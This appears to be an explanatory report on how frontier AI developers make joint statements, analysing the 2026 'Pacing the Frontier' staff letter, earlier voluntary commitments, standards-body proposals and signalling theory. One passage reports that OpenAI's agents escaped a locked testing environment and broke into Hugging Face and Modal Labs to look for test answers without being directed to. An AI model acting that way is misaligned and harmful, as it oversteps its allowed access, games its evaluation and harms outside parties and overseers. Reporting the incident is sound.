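# Joint statements by frontier AI developers: how they are made and how much weight they carry

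## What joint statements are and how AI developers came to make them

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published the same short statement on their websites about weaknesses their researchers had found in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Each company put its own name first in the title. An AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), called such joint communications rare, since the chief executives, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, are rivals.

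A joint statement is a public position that two or more frontier AI developers take together, by issuing or endorsing the same text. Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, usually listed as Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Their joint statements mostly concern how governments and companies should handle the technology, but otherwise have little in common. To judge how much weight one carries, a reader can start with who is making it and what, if anything, they have promised.

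### Who speaks and what they promise

The staff letter is the loosest kind of joint statement. On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of making better AI. More than 1,200 people signed, and two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Employees sign for themselves, so their signatures don't commit their employers to anything, and they may disagree with each other. Danny Sawyer of Google commented on the letter's website that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he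 signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman, chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, would rather the labs designed the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

Executives can agree in public without signing a joint statement. In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI. Altman, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk all praised the proposal, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". Such praise leaves open whether their companies would accept the details.

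A company endorsement puts the company's name behind a text that someone else wrote. Anthropic and OpenAI both responded to "Pacing the Frontier" in this way, though in different terms, judging by the statements quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi. Anthropic wrote "We support this petition". OpenAI wrote that AI might one day advance so fast that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to the tools for doing so. The distinction between a staff letter and a company position was already unclear in this case. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman had told reporters OpenAI helped to shape the letter's language.

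When companies write a joint statement together, each can in principle object to any word. This is realistic for two firms but much less so for a large group. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an open letter of 27 August 2026 in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Most of the signatories probably signed a text that a few others had finalised.

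Companies also sign pledges alongside a government. These usually consist of voluntary commitments, which are public promises about a company's own conduct that no law requires. Involving a government adds a party that wanted the promises and can ask about them later.

Finally, companies can found an industry body that has members, money and a governing board and keeps working after the announcement. One example is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit founded in 2023. In September 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were considering a self-regulatory body to set AI safety standards, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026).

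### Endorsing, promising, asking and agreeing

Endorsing a statement is different from promising to do something. "Pacing the Frontier", a letter signed by employees, asks the US government to act. If the government does nothing, neither the signatories nor the companies that endorsed the letter have broken their word. In July 2023, by contrast, AI companies made commitments at the White House about their own conduct. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists these commitments, which include having people inside and outside the firm attack their models in search of faults (red-teaming), restricting access to the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model), and publishing reports on what new models can and cannot safely do. A company that released a major new model without such a report would have broken a promise, and outsiders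 could see it.

Promises of that kind can also have legal consequences, even when no law requires them. A law firm's analysis, Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, could use its power over unfair and deceptive practices against a company that fails to keep a public commitment. The agency could probably do little about a company that endorsed an international effort and then lost interest. Many texts contain both promises and endorsements, so each sentence has to be classified separately. In the December cryptography statement, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI supported a government call to others and also set a deadline for upgrading their own systems.

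Companies that want a common standard can ask a government to impose one or agree on one themselves. A government rule applies to every developer in the jurisdiction, including those that refused to sign anything, and a public authority enforces it, but companies have to wait for the government to act. An agreement between companies can take effect immediately, but it covers only those that join and lasts only while they choose to stay. In the United States, rivals may generally lobby together, but an agreement between them to hold back a product can break competition law. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, mentioned antitrust as one of the difficulties of coordinating a slowdown.

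The Frontier Model Forum shows how a single organisation can both ask for regulations and settle on common practices. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, described it as a trade organisation for crafting new regulations, and perhaps the first true AI lobby. The founders' own announcement, published as Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, focuses much more on safety research, shared best practices and the exchange of information on risks. It also lists collaboration with policymakers among the Forum's aims, so both descriptions fit. A reader should judge the Forum's requests for regulation separately from its work on common practices, because these are different activities.

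Sometimes no common text exists at all, and observers assemble one. Over five weeks in the summer of 2026, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis each published an account of how governments should regulate frontier AI. Axios reported that all three agreed on a rough framework: outside testing before release, a body that sets standards and can limit access to dangerous systems, and American leadership of it. That is a fair summary as far as it goes. The three men had quite different institutions in mind, though:

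- Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release from its first day, on the pattern of the Federal Aviation Administration.
- Hassabis wanted a body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee, starting with voluntary reviews that might later become mandatory. The model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US brokerage firms.
- Altman wanted a US-led international forum that would certify countries as well as companies, like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

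For a company about to launch a product, an industry-funded reviewer with voluntary procedures would be very different from a federal agency with a veto. When three people write separately and reach similar diagnoses, that is some evidence that the diagnosis is sincere, or at least that it suits all three firms. But they have not negotiated anything, so nobody can hold Amodei to Hassabis's version, and they will still disagree over who has the last word when it is time to draft a bill.

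### The statements of 2023 and 2024

The recent history of joint statements begins on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, along with hundreds of academics and others, but Meta's leaders did not (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The statement was easy to sign because it contained no proposal or promise.

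The White House commitments followed on 21 July 2023. The fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the seven companies that made them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight commitments and intended to keep them until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market.

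One of the eight commitments was to establish or join a forum for shared safety standards. Five days later, on 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. They opened membership to other organisations that develop and deploy frontier models and show a strong commitment to safety. The Forum itself would presumably decide who met these criteria.

On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, twenty technology companies pledged to work against AI-generated content meant to deceive voters. More than four billion people in over 40 countries would vote that year (Munich Security Conference, 2024). Many of the signatories, such as TikTok, Snap and the security firm McAfee, were not frontier developers. The companies agreed to adopt "reasonable precautions" (PBS, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*,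 2024), which leaves each company a good deal of room to decide what is reasonable.

The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 had the strongest written terms. Sixteen companies, including ones from China and the United Arab Emirates, agreed that in extreme cases they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, according to a UK government press release. The British and South Korean governments secured the commitments together, and more organisations had joined by February 2025.

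Companies sometimes cooperated without taking a common position. *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that in the summer of 2025 the two companies ran safety tests on each other's public models and published the results on their own blogs.

### Why joint positions multiplied in 2026

Joint statements came much faster in 2026, partly because the US government began to interfere with product launches. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found and exploited security flaws that had been in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June officials began to act on fears about such capabilities. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, as Fortune (2026)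 reported. Axios called this improvised regulation. The administration had publicly resisted anything like a licensing agency for AI, but officials conceded in private that they could not leave the industry entirely alone. A company facing improvised regulation has a practical motive to ask for settled rules, even strict ones, because it can plan around them and they bind its competitors too.

Anthropic had already gone further on 4 June, when it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism to pause development. At the same time, it disclosed that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its internal code and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

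On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment during a cybersecurity test and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to OpenAI's account, as relayed by The Decoder, the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in network software, reached a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face because the test answers might be stored there. Nobody had directed them to attack anyone. Altman said that it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had led OpenAI to pause its model training.

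"Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week later. Its organisers must have begun before the disclosure, but the timing surely helped it attract signatures. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, quoted a count of 1,324. The August letter on cyberattacks also followed the Hugging Face incident and other breaches, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) connected the letter to them.

Two more pressures built up over the autumn. Staff resigned from Anthropic and OpenAI over safety, which made it more awkward for the companies to stay silent. Legislation on frontier AI also stalled in Congress. With no law expected, the companies could still write a joint statement or set up an industry standards body themselves.

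### Why rivals speak together at all

Anthropic or OpenAI could slow down on its own if it thought development was going too fast, but "Pacing the Frontier" says that every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to. Axios described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off.

Suppose two developers can each race or hold back. The table uses invented numbers to show the value of each outcome to one of them.

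| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4 | 1 |

If the rival holds back, a developer gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, so both developers race and each gets 1 when they could have had 3. A joint statement in favour of holding back doesn't change these payoffs, but a government can, because a penalty of more than 1 for racing would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival does. This is the best argument for a joint request to the authorities, and it explains how a company can sincerely want a rule that it will not follow on its own.

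The developers may be in a slightly different game, however. Suppose a company fears an uncontrolled race so much that racing ahead of a cautious rival is worth only 2 to it, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Its best choice then depends on what it expects the rival to do. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth *p* + 1, so it should hold back whenever *p* is above one half. Talk can help here if the rival believes it, because each company needs only enough confidence that the other will hold back. Schulman seems to have had something like this in mind, since he saw the main value of the July letter as a shared awareness that the labs need to coordinate.

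It is hard to tell from outside which game the companies are playing, but the money involved suggests the harsher one. Axios put the share of the US stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%. The game also has more than two players. American developers and officials fear that a slowdown at home would give the lead to China, where developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been closing the gap. An agreement among three companies in California does nothing to slow Chinese developers, so the July signatories asked for an international effort.

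Leading AI developers may also make joint statements out of commercial self-interest. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, and most start-ups and open-source developers do not. Critics therefore worry about regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules in their own favour. A company could sign a call for mandatory testing because it fears a race or because it wants to burden smaller competitors. The second motive is more plausible for a standards body designed by the leading firms than for the July letter, whose signatories asked for tools that would also slow their own employers.

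Even a sincere joint position doesn't remove the old incentive for anyone who stays out of it. thezvi found signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and noted that Musk's xAI was the one frontier developer conspicuously absent.

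## Choosing who signs: employees, chief executives or the company

An early choice in any joint statement is whether to ask employees, chief executives or whole companies to sign. "Pacing the Frontier" collected individual names, and two companies then added their own support, which gives readers different information from the individual signatures. The letter's website lists each signatory's employer, which is how thezvi could tell that xAI was missing.

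### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) consists of two short paragraphs and a one-sentence request to the US government. The paragraphs say that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to control them, and that society may need "the option to buy time". The request covers both technical and governance tools. The signatories don't ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

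Two non-profits helped to organise the letter, but the signatories all worked for AI companies. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list to the code-sharing site GitHub late on the first day and counted 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. The table compares the number of signatories from each employer with a rough headcount that Andrew Trask took from LinkedIn the same day and thezvi reproduced.

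| Employer | Signatories | Share of the list | Headcount on LinkedIn | Share of staff who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 5,567 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 10,473 | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 10,219 (apparently DeepMind only) | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | not counted | well under 1% |
| Others | 18 | 2% | not counted | unknown |

The last column is approximate. LinkedIn counts depend on people keeping their profiles up to date, and the Google figure is the least reliable of the three. The share drops below 0.2% when measured against all of Google, which employs well over 100,000 people. It is probably a little too high when measured against DeepMind alone, because some of the Google signatories worked elsewhere, for example in the cloud business. Meta employs tens of thousands of people, most of whom have nothing to do with frontier models. Trask's signature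 counts were slightly higher than akrolsmir's, perhaps because more people had signed by then, or because his search of the page for each company's name also picked up mentions in the comments.

Even so, an Anthropic employee was about three times as likely to sign as an OpenAI employee and about five times as likely as a DeepMind employee. At every company, more than 90% of staff did not sign on the first day. Some may disagree with the letter, some may have worried about their jobs, and many had probably not heard of it yet, but the list of signatories gives no way to tell these groups apart.

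The list leans towards senior people. It starts with the chief scientists of Thinking Machines and OpenAI, and Amodei, four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao appear further down. Neither Altman nor Hassabis is among these leading names. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) also noted staff of smaller companies such as Inherent Laboratories in London. Within days the list had grown to 1,293 names, and Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* listed two additions: Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence. A recruiter and several salespeople from Anthropic also signed. Their signatures are evidence of the mood inside the company, but not of how fast AI research will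 speed up.

The signatories wanted different things. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A colleague who posts as viemccoy signed but opposed any stop. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan. The Decoder reported that Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, wasn't sure what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become sprawling. They all supported preparing, and a reader can infer little else from any one signature.

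### What the four companies did

Shortly before midnight on 28 July, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported endorsements by Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had therefore responded on the day of publication, which is fast for a company position.

Anthropic's endorsement was the plainer of the two. The company supported the petition, noted that its chief executive, several co-founders and senior staff had signed, and linked the request to its June research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors. It also told CNN that the tools should include "the ability to slow" AI development, which is more explicit than the letter's word "pace".

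OpenAI was more careful. Its statement, as quoted by thezvi, doesn't mention the letter. Journalists reasonably called it an endorsement, because the company posted it in response to the letter and agreed with the substance of the request. But OpenAI didn't define when pacing should happen, expected the US government to lead the work, and, like Anthropic, offered no staff, money or deadline.

Google and Meta took no company position when the letter came out. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which carries CNN's report. Both companies were willing to sign a public letter that suited them, though. Four days earlier, on 24 July, they had signed "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", a letter supporting open models, which Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang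 had promoted, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Microsoft and OpenAI signed it too, and OpenAI also backed the slowdown letter within the same week. Anthropic did not sign the open-models letter, and Willison noted that it published its own position on open-weight models three days later.

Meta's position became clear on 16 September. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, considered it up to each AI company to make its technology safe. WOWO's *Zuckerberg says AI companies should set their own pace on safety* described his argument that companies already have reason to be careful because they face liability if their systems cause harm. He gave the example of Meta's Muse agent, which the company had delayed for several months over safety and security concerns without asking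 any rival to wait.

Seven weeks earlier Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, had signed "Pacing the Frontier" and commented that society might not be ready for the rate of AI progress. Zhao could speak with authority about where the technology was going, but the signature was a very poor guide to Meta's policy, which Zuckerberg decides.

### When a person speaks for the company

Lawyers distinguish two ways in which someone's words can count as a company's. A person has actual authority if the company has allowed them to speak for it, either explicitly or by giving them a job that includes doing so. A communications director who posts a statement on the company's account normally has this authority. A person has apparent authority if the company's conduct leads outsiders to reasonably believe that the person speaks for it, for instance because it gave them a senior title and sent them to negotiate.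 The company may then have to stand by what the person agrees to, even if it had privately forbidden the deal. Employees can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have it.

A research engineer who signs an open letter has no authority to set company policy. A chief executive's authority is less clear. The job normally includes stating the company's position on its ordinary business, so outsiders will tend to treat what the chief executive says about that business as the company's view. But an exceptional promise, such as shelving the main product for a year, might need the board's approval, and the board can also replace the chief executive who made it.

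This is why people add that they are signing "in a personal capacity". Once they have warned outsiders not to treat the words as the company's, it is much harder for anyone to claim that they reasonably did. The "Pacing the Frontier" website has a notice of this sort above the signatories' comments, while the list of signatories gives their job titles and employers. Organisers want both, because the titles attract attention and the disclaimer lets people sign without asking permission. The disclaimer works better for a staff scientist than for a chief executive. Amodei can hardly support pacing as a private citizen and disregard that view when he runs Anthropic.

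A company can also remove the doubt by adopting what its people have said, which lawyers call ratification. Anthropic came close to this when it supported the petition and mentioned its chief executive's signature in the same sentence. After that, it mattered little whether Amodei had signed personally or for the company.

These rules matter most when there is a promise to enforce. "Pacing the Frontier" contains none, although it has already come up in a lawsuit. The rules also suggest a simple test for ordinary readers, which is whether a company that did the opposite of what the letter says could truthfully claim that nobody had ever spoken for it. Meta could claim this, but Anthropic couldn't.

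At Google, it is not obvious whose signature to look for. Google DeepMind is part of Google, which Alphabet owns, and Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Google and Alphabet. Hassabis was DeepMind's chief executive when he proposed a standards body on 14 July, but Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) described the proposal as a "personal manifesto". He stepped down three weeks later. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, described the change as part of a larger restructuring that followed model delays and prominent departures.

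*The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which contains messages from Pichai and Hassabis, sets out Google's new arrangement. Hassabis became chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, with more time for what Pichai called shaping the future of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over development of the Gemini models and reports to Pichai. Hassabis may well speak for Alphabet on AI policy more often than he used to. But if Google promised to hold back a Gemini model, Kavukcuoglu would have to carry out the promise, with Pichai's backing. In his message, about a week after almost 200 Google employees had signed a letter about pacing, Pichai told the DeepMind teams, "We have to accelerate all this work". The employees had asked for a way to slow everyone together, not for Google to slow alone, so he wasn't contradicting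 them outright, but his words are better evidence of Google's intentions than their signatures.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Companies have an interest in looking responsible whether or not they are. Economists who study this sort of problem have mainly found that a statement is informative when it is harder for an insincere party to make than for a sincere one.

Michael Spence gave the classic example in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Able workers are worth 2 to an employer and less able workers 1, but the employer can't tell them apart. An amount of education *y* costs a less able worker *y*, but it costs an able worker only *y*/2 because they find it easier. The employer pays 2 to everyone who reaches a required level of education and 1 to everyone else, so reaching that level raises a worker's pay by 1. Less able workers won't meet a requirement above 1, because it would cost them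 more than they would gain, while able workers will meet any requirement below 2, because it costs them less than 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the two groups correctly, even if nobody learns anything useful at school. This works because education costs the two groups different amounts, and a requirement that cost everyone the same wouldn't separate them, however high it was.

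An AI company can post on social media with almost no effort or risk, whether or not it is sincere. Letting outside inspectors check what is running in its data centres is stronger evidence of sincerity, because a company that plans to cheat has much more to lose from the inspection than one that doesn't.

A statement can carry some information even when lying carries no penalty. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed how much in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), and their model fits a company advising a government fairly well. Suppose the company knows how strict a rule the danger warrants, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the government knows only that every level is equally likely. The government wants to set exactly the right level, and the company wants the rule to be 0.1 laxer than that. If the government believed any number it was given, the company would understate the level,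 so an exact report isn't credible.

A rough report can be credible, such as whether the right level in this example is below or above 0.7. If the company says "below", the government's best guess is halfway between 0 and 0.7, so it sets a rule of 0.35. If the company says "above", the government sets 0.85. A company that knows the right level is exactly 0.7 wants a rule of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it doesn't care which message it sends. If the right level is lower, the company prefers 0.35, and if it is higher, the company prefers 0.85, so it does best by telling the truth. If the company wanted a rule laxer than the right level by 0.25 or more, no message would be credible.

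Cheap talk is credible only when the two sides want nearly the same thing, and even then only in broad terms. A company's claim that the danger is serious enough to need new tools may be believable even if a detailed estimate from the same company would not be.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, applied this literature to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). They described four ways in which a government or company can make its intentions more credible:

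- It can tie its own hands with a public commitment that would be embarrassing or politically expensive to break.
- It can sink costs at the start, for example by paying for large testing facilities.
- It can accept costs that continue into the future, such as regular verification or an account of how it uses the chips in its data centres.
- It can pay costs up front that it may later earn back, as when it invests in models whose workings people can understand more easily.

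One of their examples was Anthropic's decision to hold back its Claude model until another company had released a comparable product. They read this as a sign of restraint, since Anthropic gave up the chance to be first. Toner sat on the board of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, when the report came out.

By this standard, the July endorsements committed the companies only weakly. Critics can quote them if Anthropic or OpenAI later lobbies against pacing tools, but that would do the companies little harm. Meta's delay of Muse looks like a bigger sacrifice, since a company that waits months to launch a product presumably loses revenue. It isn't clear what the delay signals, though, because a company that cared only about profit would also hold back an agent that was likely to cause a scandal. And the delay is evidence about how Meta treats its own products, not about its support for a joint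 approach, which Zuckerberg had plainly rejected.

### How far an endorsement should change a reader's mind

An example with made-up numbers can show how much the value of an endorsement as evidence depends on what a company gives up by making it. Call a company sincere if it would accept a costly rule on the pace of development, and suppose a reader starts by thinking there is a 30% chance that a company is sincere. Suppose also that sincere companies endorse a letter like "Pacing the Frontier" 90% of the time, and that insincere ones do so 60% of the time because it is good publicity.

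Imagine 1,000 such companies. Three hundred are sincere, and 270 of those endorse the letter. The other 700 are insincere, and 420 of those endorse it too. That makes 690 endorsements, of which 270, or about 39%, come from sincere companies. Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation:

chance of sincerity after an endorsement = (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.39

The endorsement has raised the reader's estimate that a company is sincere from 30% to 39%. Suppose endorsing also requires something burdensome, such as accepting inspectors, so that only 15% of insincere companies endorse. There are still 270 sincere endorsements but only 105 insincere ones, so the chance of sincerity rises to 72%. The whole difference comes from deterring more insincere companies, since the sincere ones behave the same way in both cases.

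| | Insincere companies that endorse | Chance of sincerity after an endorsement | Chance of sincerity after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap endorsement | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| Costly endorsement | 15% | 72% | 5% |

When an endorsement takes little effort and nearly every sincere company gives it, silence is more informative than support. In the first row, an endorsement adds 9 percentage points, while silence (last column) takes away 20. That 20-point drop is too large for Google and Meta, because the calculation assumes that a sincere company would endorse the letter 90% of the time, which is too high for a very large company that had only a day to react. If sincere and insincere companies were equally slow, silence would not help distinguish them. A reader can learn far more about Meta from Zuckerberg's remarks in September than from its refusal to comment in July.

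If the example is applied to OpenAI, an insincere company in its place would also have been quite likely to endorse the letter, given that OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach only a week earlier.

Financial Express reported that Altman was in Washington that week to meet officials and lawmakers, shortly before a deadline in President Trump's June executive order on AI. By Altman's own account, OpenAI had also helped shape the wording of the letter it was agreeing with. Anthropic's endorsement was predictable for a different reason, because the company had called for a pause mechanism in June. Readers who believed Anthropic then learned little from its support in July.

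### Why a thousand signatures are not a thousand signals

The same calculation can't simply be repeated for every name on the list. In the version of the example where endorsing is easy, a sincere company is 1.5 times as likely to endorse as an insincere one. If each employee's signature were equally strong evidence about the company, and independent of the others, ten signatures would raise the reader's confidence that the company is sincere from 30% to 96%, and twenty would raise it past 99.9%. The more than 500 signatures from Anthropic alone would make the reader almost certain.

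The signatures are not independent. Everyone signed the same text in the same few days, a week after the same security breach. Colleagues talk and forward links, and people notice when their chief executive's name is near the top. Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem, which also arises when they interview many people from the same village. If *n* answers have an average correlation of *r*, they are worth about *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent answers. For 1,000 signatures and an invented correlation of 0.1, that comes to about ten. Another thousand signatures would add almost nothing, because at that correlation no number of signatures is worth more than ten independent ones.

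The correlation is probably lower between companies than within one. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, had a point when he told Nolan that it was striking to see staff of bitter rivals agree. Sixty-two signatures from Meta, whose management had not supported the letter, may carry more weight than the last few hundred from Anthropic, where signing meant agreeing with management.

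The signatures are good evidence that many people who build frontier models worry about automated research. They are much weaker evidence that OpenAI or Google would accept a rule that cost it money, and more signatures from engineers would not change that.

### What individuals can do that companies can't

An individual's signature can still be as valuable as a company's, partly because employees can be franker. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". He compared an intelligence explosion, the point at which AI's ability to create better AIs becomes critical, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. OpenAI itself wrote about acceleration that may become too high at some point in the future, which tells readers less about what researchers fear.

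Staff can also put pressure on their employer. In February 2026 more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter in solidarity with Anthropic, which was refusing to let the US government use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) pointed out that the signatures could push the two companies to set the same limits while the Pentagon was negotiating with them. Outsiders can also use such letters, and signers can't control how others summarise even a carefully worded one. In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of AI companies that their own top scientists agreed with him about the danger. He described the scientists' request as "a pause button", which is stronger than anything in the text they had signed.

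The effect of this pressure is hard to measure. Fortune (2026) linked the July letter to steps OpenAI and Anthropic took to pause training while they investigated security incidents, but added that both were reportedly working on more powerful models at the same time. Altman had said OpenAI paused because of the Hugging Face breach, so the letter may have made little difference.

An individual's signature can also outlast a company's policy. Zuckerberg could distance Meta from a coordinated slowdown, but he couldn't withdraw Zhao's name. The scientists' signatures also stand if a chief executive leaves. Employees can go further after signing. Jacob Coxon, who appears on akrolsmir's list as an Anthropic employee, resigned in September with a public warning about AI companies. Giving up a job at Anthropic is a far greater sacrifice than adding a name to a website, and a company can't show its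 conviction that way.

Some of the 267 anonymous signatories probably expected to face consequences just for signing, though others may just have wanted privacy. Anonymity protects them from those consequences, which also makes their signatures less informative.

### Checking that the names are real

All of this assumes that the people listed actually signed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Anyone could fill in the online form, and the list soon included the names of Xi Jinping, the president of China, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun said publicly that he hadn't signed and didn't agree with the letter. The institute stopped displaying new signatures until it could catch up on checking them. By then journalists were writing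 about the false names as well as the proposal.

To guard against fake signatures, organisers can email each signatory a link that they have to open before their name appears. This stops careless pranks, but it proves only that somebody controls the email address. For an employee letter, organisers can require a work address, which also confirms the employer, although some people won't want their company's mail system to hold a record of what they signed. Organisers can contact the most prominent signatories directly, because those names do the most damage if they are false. Checking takes time, and public attention to a letter fades within days, so organisers who expect many signatures need to have checkers ready before the launch, or to collect and check the important names in advance.

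Outsiders can check some of the signatures. Anthropic confirmed those of its chief executive and several co-founders when it endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", and many other signatories posted about the letter under their own names. For the anonymous entries, which make up almost a quarter of the first day's list, readers have to trust the organisers that each is a real employee and that nobody signed twice. An OpenAI employee well known online as roon is listed under that pseudonym. According to roon, the signature was originally in a real name, but the organisers chose "roon" because they thought it was cooler.

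## Turning one company's proposal into a shared plan for a standards body

On 17 June 2026 about a dozen technology executives had a private lunch with the leaders of the G7 countries in Evian, France. Days earlier the Trump administration had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which gave the other governments a new reason to ask who controls frontier AI. Altman spoke first and suggested an international forum, possibly led by the US, to set standards for advanced models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters afterwards that the countries and companies in the room had been "coalescing" around the idea. An OpenAI official said Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, had compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which the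 G20 countries set up after the 2008 financial crisis.

Amodei and Hassabis also spoke, but made different points. Amodei wanted countries to cooperate on access to frontier models, on trade in chips, and against AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and he wanted to leave China out, according to a source who talked to CNBC. Hassabis asked for a US-led standards body working closely with other democracies. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) combined these views into one position and attributed the exclusion of China to "the tech leaders" in general. Two weeks later, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) treated the remarks as the companies' own proposal, which governments could accept or amend.

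Nobody has published a text that the companies agreed on at Evian. Most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous sources and from OpenAI's briefing, and OpenAI had an interest in describing a consensus around its chief executive's idea. The companies may not have agreed on China at all. Only a month earlier, Lehane had said that OpenAI would support a US-led global body with China as a member, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In the Financial Times on 1 July, Altman offered the technology to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Readers told only that "AI executives" wanted China excluded would have attributed Anthropic's view to OpenAI.

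### What Hassabis proposed

On 14 July, Hassabis made the idea concrete in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposed a US standards body modelled on FINRA. The industry would provide most of the body's funding, and the federal government would supervise it.

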